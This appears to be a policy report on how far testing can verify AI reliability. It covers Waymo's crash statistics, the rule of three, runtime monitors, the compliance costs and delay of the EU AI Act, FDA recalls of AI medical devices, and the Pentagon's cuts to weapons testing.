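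An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found a benefit, though a smaller one for crashes in general. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage.

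Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference. In early 2026 it was driving over 4 million miles a week, a pace at which 11 billion miles would take about 53 years. A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to prove. If the cars' true death rate were 80 per cent below the national one, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would probably succeed. Waymo could reach that total in about another 18 months, although a fair comparison would need a death rate for the streets it uses.

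This mileage does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's claim, which was about what a company can prove before deployment. Waymo collected the miles largely by carrying passengers.

### When a clean test misleads

The rule of three is valid only if the test cases resemble real use. Suppose 5 per cent of a program's real cases are hard, and that it fails on 2 per cent of the hard ones and 0.01 per cent of the easy ones. Its failure rate in use is about 1 in 900. If only 1 per cent of the test cases are hard, the measured rate will be about 1 in 3,300. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody could calculate the failure rate in one environment from the rate measured in another. Waymo's results, for example, come from city streets with no appreciable snow, and its comparison leaves out freeways.

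Failures can also share a cause. If 3,000 test scans come from 30 hospitals, and the program either works in a hospital or fails throughout it, the testers have only 30 independent trials. A test with no failures then shows only that the program works in at least about 90 per cent of hospitals.

Backups also help less when they share causes of failure. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Inputs that are hard for one programming team tend to be hard for the others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software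 design diversity*, still find clear evidence that several versions are somewhat more reliable than one.

The same problem affects human oversight. Say a program misreads 1 scan in 100 and a doctor working alone misreads 5 in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 1 scan in 2,000. If blurred images cause most of the mistakes, the doctor might miss half of the program's errors, and both would be wrong on 1 scan in 200. Testing the doctor and the program separately would not show which rate is correct.

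Software updates are a further difficulty because the existing evidence is about the old version. Littlewood and Strigini say that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that testing can rule this out only if the repaired program runs for a long time. Waymo combines the results of all its software releases, which is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect but can't show that the latest release is safe. If a company driving 4 million miles a week replaced its software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles, a sixteenth of what the calculation for deaths requires. Waymo says it evaluates each release separately before using it.

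### Ways to need less testing

Limiting the conditions a system operates in does not reduce the number of trials required by the rule of three. A company that limits its cars to one city still needs 275 million miles to make the same claim about deaths. But its tests can cover that city properly, and it can exclude roads the cars handle badly. This works only if something keeps the system within those limits. Software can stop a taxi from leaving a mapped area, but it is harder to keep a medical program from being used on patients unlike those in its trial, and that job may fall to the overseer.

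**Runtime monitors.** A runtime monitor is a simple program that watches a complicated one as it runs and switches to a safe fallback if something is wrong. A drone's AI might choose the route while a monitor checks only whether the drone is about to leave its permitted area and, if so, makes it land. As with a human overseer, only the dangerous outputs that the monitor misses lead to accidents. If the AI produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 flights and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those, an accident happens once in a million flights. Showing this by testing the whole drone would take about three million flights without an accident. Testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 flights without a dangerous output from the AI and 3,000 dangerous situations without a miss by the monitor, though we can be slightly less confident that both results hold than that either one does.

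Testers have to create most of the dangerous situations artificially, so they assume these resemble the ones the AI will cause. The monitor also needs its own source of information, because a faulty position sensor would otherwise mislead both programs. There also has to be a safe fallback, and an airliner in flight can't stop safely the way a taxi usually can.

Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that a very simple monitor follows its specification, but such a proof is impractical for most large AI models. *Design for Validation* recommends planning for proof from the start by designing systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. As Littlewood and Strigini note, a proof still covers only a formal description of the monitor and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

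Bayesian methods combine what testers believed before a test with its results. In a simple case, earlier evidence counts as a number of failure-free trials. If testers judge a previous version's record to be equivalent to 2,000 failure-free trials of the new one, they need only 1,000 more to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but if they judge it equivalent to 500, they need 2,500 more. The reduction in testing depends on how similar the versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software.

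Prior evidence adds little support for a claim that a system meets an extreme reliability requirement. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To conclude from that test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer must have already believed this before the test. A company's good record does not justify such a belief, because even if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects, the estimated chance of success in the eleventh is only 11 in 12.

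**Staged release.** A company can put a system into limited use, count the failures and expand only if the results are good. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, so the company should expect at most about three failures in the next 3,000. If those also produce no failures, it can allow 6,000 more and still expect at most about three, so each stage can be as large as all earlier use combined.

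Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of driverless cars for this reason, with regulations that change as evidence comes in. Waymo expanded similarly, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios and found that earlier release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time, partly because the cars would improve faster.

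Staged release depends on people noticing failures, the company reporting them and someone being able to halt the expansion. It also exposes the public to a system before the evidence is complete, which is much easier to justify for a taxi than for a reactor. Human review is especially valuable in the early stages, when cases are few enough for a person to check every one, as doctors do in Utah's prescription pilot.

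**Pre-approved change plans.** In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will test each one and what the risks are. For example, the maker of an eye-screening program could plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the update only if it still detected at least 85 per cent of disease cases in a fixed set of patients. Updates that stay within the plan don't need a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. They don't need another assessment for changes the provider planned and documented at the first one.

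Such plans reduce repeated reviews more than they reduce testing, since the maker still has to test each update. They also depend on the maker foreseeing what might go wrong. If the maker tests every update on the same patients, it may end up choosing versions that happen to suit those patients, so it needs a supply of new patients.

### What testing can verify

The table shows how many clean trials different requirements take at 95 per cent confidence:

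| Requirement | Clean testing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 100 cases | 300 cases | depends on the supply of cases |
| Fewer than 1 error in 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases | depends on the supply of cases |
| Fewer road deaths than 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 16 months at 4 million miles a week |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 34 years with 100 copies |
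| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years with 100 copies |

Testing can verify that a system meets a limit on ordinary errors when the task recurs often and someone can check the answers, as in reading scans or sorting claims. It can also verify a detection rate like the 85 per cent in the eye-screening trial, which needed only 198 patients with more than mild disease. A large fleet of driverless cars can supply enough evidence to verify a limit on the deaths they cause, but only after release.

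No feasible amount of testing can verify a rate of one failure per billion hours. Testing also cannot show how a system will behave in conditions unlike those tested, so it gives only partial evidence of robustness. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while accepting that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: setting a lower requirement, or no longer expecting experiments to prove that a system meets it.

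Human oversight can't close the gap between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability that a rule requires. Suppose 30,000 hours of testing without a failure have shown that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, and the rule allows one failure per billion hours. The system might still fail 100,000 times as often as the rule allows. Even if an overseer caught 99 per cent of the failures, the rest could still occur up to 1,000 times as often as the rule allows. For systems this critical, regulators would do better to require safeguards that engineers can check, such as a simple monitor, an independent fallback and firm limits on where the system operates, than to set a failure rate that nobody can test.

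## What do the standards cost, and do they slow adoption?

A company that has run 3,000 tests without a failure still has to document them, may have to pay someone to check the documents, and then has to wait for a decision. Most civilian evidence on these burdens comes from European AI law and from medical devices and government purchasing in the US.

### The price of complying with the EU AI Act

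Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced the most detailed cost estimate, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, for the European Commission before the Act became law. They took a system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks each requirement would create, and used a model from Germany's Federal Statistical Office to estimate how long each task would take.

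| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total cost of the standards is 17 per cent of the development cost. Human oversight accounts for more than a quarter of that total, so a regulator who accepts oversight in place of proof of reliability still imposes a cost.

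The 17 per cent applies to a company that previously did none of this work. Renda and colleagues expected the cost to be about 36 per cent lower by 2025, because companies would do some of the work anyway and get better at the rest. That would bring it down to about €18,700, or 11 per cent. They did not count the cost of legal advice or consultants.

Certification, in which an outside body examines the system, would add €16,800 to €23,000 per system. A company might also need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for how it designs, tests and monitors its products. This would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A start-up with a single €170,000 product could pay more for the procedures than for the product. For a company with ten such products, the setup cost would be €19,300 to €33,000 per product.

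A much larger estimate of €31 billion soon overshadowed these. It came from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation, which also put the cost to a smaller firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that led the 2021 study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It said Mueller had probably applied the 17 per cent to all investment in AI, but the study assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk and that companies already did part of the work. Applying both corrections reduces the €31 billion to about €2 billion.

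The €400,000 figure is harder to dismiss. CEPS thinks it is the highest estimate for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended including the cost of that system, while Commission staff called its inclusion "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have one. Each side may be right about different companies, since an established maker of medical devices has such procedures but a start-up entering its first regulated market may not.

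Later estimates have not settled the matter. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, still uses the €31 billion figure in its headline and puts the initial cost for some companies with 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier official estimate of at most about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It adds that no reliable calculations exist, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

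### Why Europe postponed the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses the Act lists, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The change took effect six days before the original August 2026 date.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. They are supposed to tell companies how to meet vague requirements, such as Article 15's "appropriate" accuracy. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, and the two bodies missed their deadline of August 31, 2025. Companies may comply without the standards, but authorities presume that a company following them meets the law. In some cases, a company that follows them can also assess itself instead of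 paying an outside body. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

Small and medium-sized firms complained more about unclear requirements than about bureaucracy. When the Commission asked them about their difficulties, 30 per cent named uncertainty about the Act's scope and which rules applied, 18 per cent named access to standards and guidance, and 8 per cent named bureaucratic hurdles or duplicate procedures.

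The European Commission estimated that waiting for the standards would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year. It assumed that costs would be 34 per cent higher without standards, based on 44 responses to a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Of the respondents, 20 per cent expected an increase of more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The average is 34 per cent only if the remaining 40 per cent, who gave no figure, are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises the average to about 57 per cent and the estimated saving to €113 million to €340 million a year. With so few responses, neither estimate deserves much weight.

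The European Commission expected its AI amendments together to save €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of that would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Legislators kept a weaker version of the duty, so companies may save less. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029, but that covers a whole package of digital reforms.

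Consumer groups and other non-profits, along with some standards bodies, objected that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that had hired engineers to meet the 2026 deadline had, in effect, spent money that its competitors saved. The Commission accepted that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but considered the delay proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely costly.

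The effects will also outlast the delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. The extra 16 months let more systems qualify for this exemption. The postponement delays the EU AI Act's duties on both accuracy and human oversight, so it did not trade one safeguard for the other.

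### Medical devices: quick reviews and early recalls

The FDA has reviewed AI devices for three decades, so its record is more informative than forecasts about European rules that do not yet apply. According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, 97 per cent of the 952 devices authorised up to 2024 used the 510(k) route, which is for products similar to one already on sale. The median review took 134 days for 510(k) devices, 264 days for new types of device without a close predecessor (the "de novo" route), and 349 days for the few that needed premarket approval, the strictest review.

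Reviews in 2024 were a little slower, with a median of 162 days and a range of 23 to 887, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The count starts when the company applies, so it leaves out any time the company spent running a trial beforehand.

Many companies never ran a clinical trial of their device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found study details for only 53 per cent. Six had a randomised trial. The 510(k) route does not require companies to test a device on patients before clearance, which helps explain how a review can be finished in four or five months.

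In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined recalls among 950 AI devices. Sixty devices were recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Companies issued 43 per cent of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

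The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for validated devices (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if companies recalled 3.5 per cent of validated devices, they would recall about 9 per cent of the others.

This does not prove that validation prevents recalls. Careful companies may be more likely both to run trials and to build good products, and some companies may have validated a device without saying so in the public summary. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push them to launch early, but these companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers.

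Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require trials before clearance, or grant temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Temporary clearance would give patients access sooner, but would expose more of them to an unproven device.

### Who should do the testing?

Few hospitals have the staff or data to test every product themselves. In the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, a group that included leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems, universities and technology companies, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". The laboratories would test health AI on patient data from different places and share the results, so that hospitals would not each have to repeat the work.

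Republican members of Congress and some start-up investors objected that the laboratories would benefit incumbents. CHAI's members included Microsoft, Google and leading academic hospitals, and a hospital that ran a laboratory might also develop AI products and end up judging a competitor's. In 2025 federal health officials publicly distanced themselves from CHAI and repeated the objection. CHAI turned to voluntary guidance and published it that September with the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals. By the end of 2025 the laboratories had no official role in FDA review.

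The critics have a point about fixed costs, because a $100,000 test is a far more serious expense for a company with five employees than for Microsoft. But a shared laboratory could help the small company, which may have no other way to get patient data from ten hospitals. Whether incumbents gain depends on details such as who owns the laboratory, who sets the pass mark, and whether a developer can have its product tested elsewhere.

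### What government buyers say

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the most useful recent source on the buyers' side. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies and interviewed officials there and at the Department of Commerce.

Officials from all five agencies said ordinary purchasing is too slow for AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), leaders said a contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. The agencies also lacked experts. Staff buying software to detect cyberattacks had trouble getting data scientists and security specialists, which delayed the purchase. A VA team buying software to help assess benefits claims struggled to decide how to compare the bids.

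Testing was also a problem, mainly because officials did not know how to do it. NIST, the US standards institute, told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests exist yet because AI services vary so much. Some obstacles were unrelated to assurance. For example, the US Army turned down targeting software for a combat vehicle because the licence would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year.

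Saving time on contracting can also make testing harder. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get an AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract did not allow FEMA to require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

Slower adoption is not always a loss, though it would look like one to anyone who measured success by the number of AI systems in use. In January 2023 the VA abandoned software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. The VA never put it into production.

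GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so they do not represent federal buying as a whole. It also relied on officials' accounts and did not measure how many months each obstacle added. Still, these buyers complained about contracts and a lack of expertise, not about too much required testing.

### When is a delay worth it?

Critics of testing rules argue that delay costs lives when a system would have saved them, and supporters reply that faulty systems cost lives too. The two can be compared directly. Here are invented assumptions for a hospital warning system:

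- A working version prevents 10 deaths a month.
- A faulty version causes 10 extra deaths a month.
- There is a 20 per cent chance that the version ready for release is faulty.
- Testing takes four months and finds 80 per cent of faults.
- Without testing, hospitals take 12 months to notice a fault.
- Once someone finds a fault, the developer takes equally long to repair it in either case.

A four-month delay results in 40 more deaths. Testing has a 16 per cent chance (20 per cent × 80 per cent) of finding a real fault. Finding it before release avoids 120 extra deaths over a year. Leaving aside the four months already counted, it also gives hospitals a working version a year earlier, which prevents another 120 deaths. On average, testing therefore saves about 38 lives (16 per cent of 240), slightly fewer than the 40 lost to the delay.

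The general rule is:

longest delay worth accepting = chance of a fault × share of faults that testing finds × time to notice a fault without testing × (1 + harm ÷ benefit)

Harm and benefit are the monthly figures for a faulty and a working version. With the assumptions above, the answer is 3.8 months. Changing them one at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Longest delay worth accepting |
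|---|---|
| None | 3.8 months |
| 5% chance of a fault instead of 20% | 1.0 month |
| Testing finds 30% of faults instead of 80% | 1.4 months |
| Hospitals notice a fault after 1 month instead of 12 | 0.3 months |
| Hospitals notice a fault after 36 months | 11.5 months |
| A faulty version causes 50 extra deaths a month | 11.5 months |

How long testing should last depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, how likely a fault is, and how long people would take to notice it. If the benefit and the harm both double, the right length of testing stays the same. The fact that a system would save many lives each month is therefore not enough to justify shorter testing, because a faulty version of such an important system may do correspondingly more harm.

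These inputs are hard to find. The share of AI devices that have been recalled, 6 per cent, is a poor estimate of the chance of a serious fault, because some recalls are minor and some faults never lead to a recall. Noticing a fault can take a long time, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

Good human oversight can justify a much shorter test. If doctors stop 80 per cent of the harm from a faulty version and report problems promptly enough for hospitals to notice the fault after three months, the longest delay worth accepting falls from 3.8 months to about 0.6. Nominal oversight leaves it at 3.8 months, so a regulator needs to know which kind a hospital has.

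A staged release can reduce the harm caused by delaying a system for testing. If half the hospitals use the system during the four-month test, with doctors checking every output so that a faulty version does no harm, the expected loss from the delay falls from 40 lives to 24. The test would then be clearly worthwhile.

But the calculation leaves out products that developers abandon because of the cost of compliance. Suppose that cost creates a 5 per cent chance that the developer gives up on a system that would have prevented 10 deaths a month for five years. The expected loss is 30 lives, almost as many as the four-month delay would cause. For a small company that must pay €330,000 for its first quality management system, giving up may be a bigger risk than a few more months of testing.

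### Does assurance speed adoption?

Supporters of standards often say that assurance creates trust, which leads people to adopt AI. The UK government makes this argument, and the European Commission's original assessment of the AI Act predicted that greater trust would increase the use of AI. The Commission repeated that prediction in 2025 without measuring the effect, and also warned that uncertainty about how to apply the Act could discourage adoption.

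People can use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66 per cent said they used AI regularly but only 46 per cent said they were willing to trust it. Much everyday use, such as drafting an email, involves low stakes, so trust may matter more when a hospital buys a diagnostic system. Even then, survey answers about trust do not show what a buyer would do.

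Figures on actual growth are also hard to interpret. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list of AI devices reached 1,614 authorisations by October 2026, with new versions of the same product counted separately. Mandatory review clearly has not stopped companies from bringing AI devices to market, but the number might have grown faster without it. An authorisation does not show that any doctor uses the device.

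Insurance claims come closer to measuring use. In 2023 Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford searched US claims for medical AI and found that only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic retinopathy, had passed 10,000 claims. The retinopathy result fits the trust argument, since the eye-screening system IDx-DR had passed a demanding trial. But insurers had also agreed to pay for these uses, which alone could explain why clinics adopted them. Epic's sepsis model spread without comparable evidence, perhaps because Epic already supplied the hospitals' records software.

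A proper test would compare similar products with and without independent assurance, sold at the same price and with the same insurance coverage. Even if the assured products sold better, a regulator would need to check that they also performed better, because a certificate that is easy to obtain could increase sales just as much. Such a certificate would also give overseers a reason to check the machine less, even though it was no more reliable.

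### Four causes of delay

"Testing delays" can refer to several kinds of delay. Suppose an AI product reaches the market a year late because the company spent two months testing it, three months on documents, five months waiting for an assessor and two months repairing a fault. Halving the testing would save one month. Hiring enough assessors to cut the wait to one month would save four, without weakening the requirement.

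Some tests take a long time because the cases are rare or the outcomes take months to appear. Staged release and temporary clearance let people benefit from the system while the evidence accumulates. Shortening the test also saves time, but leaves the company with less evidence to offer.

A company may have to prove the same thing under two laws. The European Union now allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's duties where product-safety law already gives equal protection, and it has moved AI in machinery to the machinery sector's own rules. It also told the Commission to publish, by August 2027, guidance on combining the two sets of requirements. Such changes can save money without reducing what anyone learns about the system, provided the two laws require the same evidence.

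In 2021, Renda and colleagues found that qualified assessment bodies were in "extremely short supply" in Europe and could not estimate their fees without clear requirements and test procedures. Training more assessors will therefore help only if someone finishes the standards they are supposed to apply. Regulators can shorten the queue by exempting products from assessment, but they lose the evidence those assessments would have produced.

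If a test in the month before launch shows that a scanner program fails on one make of machine, the repair delays the launch and people blame the test. The remedy is to test earlier, when changes are cheaper. Officials running the Pentagon's Maven project, which uses AI to find possible targets in images, told GAO that they gave several companies small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, runs reliability tests before it signs contracts lasting several years. If a product fails at that stage, the buyer has paid only for a small trial and can still choose a different product.

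## What happened when the US military put speed ahead of testing?

Small trial contracts can save the Pentagon time without reducing the evidence it gets, but since May 2025 it has also tried riskier ways to speed up. It has cut the office that checks its weapons tests, let officials waive some requirements and set a target of adopting new AI models within 30 days of release. During that time, it reportedly used AI to help plan attacks on Iran.

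### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The version in force in early 2026 was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

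A commander may therefore exercise judgement only beforehand, as with a fire-and-forget missile, so the directive also has extensive rules on testing. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or get further instructions from an operator. Operators need a display they can understand, feedback on the weapon's status and clear steps for switching functions on and off. After significant changes, the services must test again.

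The directive sets no pass mark. It makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials must verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability, and that its controls and the operators' training allow for human judgement. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

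- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks by firing at objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

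Weapons exempt from review by the three senior officials must still be tested. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need", but on paper the waiver does not cover the separate section on testing.

The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover software that analyzes satellite images and recommends a building to bomb, even though a crew then bombs the building. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) also argues for updating the definitions.

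### Fewer testers and faster deadlines

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the services' trials of weapons in realistic conditions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order reduced its staff from 94 to 46. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts might speed up fielding but risked losing an independent check.

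A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. The lost posts included many of the "action officers" who assess individual programmes. Dividing the 173 systems by the number of staff gives almost four systems per person, up from about two before the cuts. The armed services run the trials themselves, so the cuts did not directly cancel any, but they left fewer outsiders to notice if a trial was too easy.

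In November 2025 Hegseth ordered a broader overhaul of weapons buying, which included reducing test oversight and streamlining test requirements. Then, on January 9, 2026, he issued an AI strategy, published as a memorandum by the Department of War (2026), the department's newer, secondary name. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its main demands:

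- The Pentagon should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and should make this a primary criterion when it chooses suppliers.
- The main AI projects must report monthly on how fast they deploy.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute. The "blockers" it is meant to remove include obstacles in security approval, contracting, and test and evaluation.

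In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" and said, "we are blowing up these barriers."

It appears the board could waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute. Federal law does require the test office to approve operational test plans for major weapons programmes, but a modest software purchase may not count as a major programme, even if the software influences many attacks.

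Thirty days is long enough for some useful tests. If the Pentagon keeps a set of labeled images, it could probably run a new model on 3,000 of them in a day. By the rule of three, a perfect score would put the model's error rate on similar images below 1 in 1,000. Trials with soldiers take longer because the soldiers have to learn the system, use it under pressure and encounter some of its failures. A tight deadline is therefore most likely to cut short the tests of whether people can oversee the model.

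The strategy also required AI companies to let the military use their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions". It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In October, the company asked a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the label.

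The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how to fight a war. But the dispute removed one party that had technical knowledge and could refuse, soon after the Pentagon had weakened its own independent testers.

In June 2026 the White House made the preference for speed presidential policy with Memorandum 11. The memorandum demands reliability and testing, but it also requires the military and intelligence agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It asked for standard testing methods within 120 days, by October 3, and for plans that include an AI test range. It does not specify what should happen when a system is ready to deploy but the tests are unfinished, so officials must decide which barriers are "unnecessary".

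### The missing update

The memorandum also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have issued one without releasing it, but until a text appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the testing rules have changed.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had questioned the deadline in June. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, both from autonomous weapons and from software that recommends targets. He added that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, and that an enemy might provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

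A Pentagon official responded to such concerns in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* by saying that "a human operator has always been in the loop" under the directive. This is misleading if it means that a person must approve each attack. The 2023 text allows weapons that attack without further human input and, subject to review, some that no operator supervises.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for its planners (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

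The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would put some limits into law. NOTUS reports that it would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents and test results. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive these rules, because it has no power over statutes. But the bill does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the vaguest phrase it takes from the directive. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

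### The case for speed

The Pentagon's strongest complaint is about its own security approval, called an authority to operate, which software needs before it can run on a military network. This can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer may have replaced the approved model several times. Soldiers then use an older and probably less accurate system than civilians can buy. The approval mainly concerns whether the software is secure, not whether it identifies targets correctly, so the Pentagon could speed it up without losing any evidence about accuracy, for example by having one service accept another's approval. The strategy obscures this difference by listing security approval, contracting and testing together as "blockers".

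Competition is another argument for speed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some senior military and defence leaders have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If China can find and strike targets in minutes, an American force that takes hours might lose before it can complete its more careful procedures. This is a good reason to want fast systems but a weaker reason to buy them untested, because a fast system that misidentifies targets wastes missiles and reveals where they were launched.

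AI can also save a great deal of labour. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco described how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. In exercises, about 20 people did targeting work comparable to that of some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The people no longer needed could do other work, stay out of danger, or check the targets more carefully.

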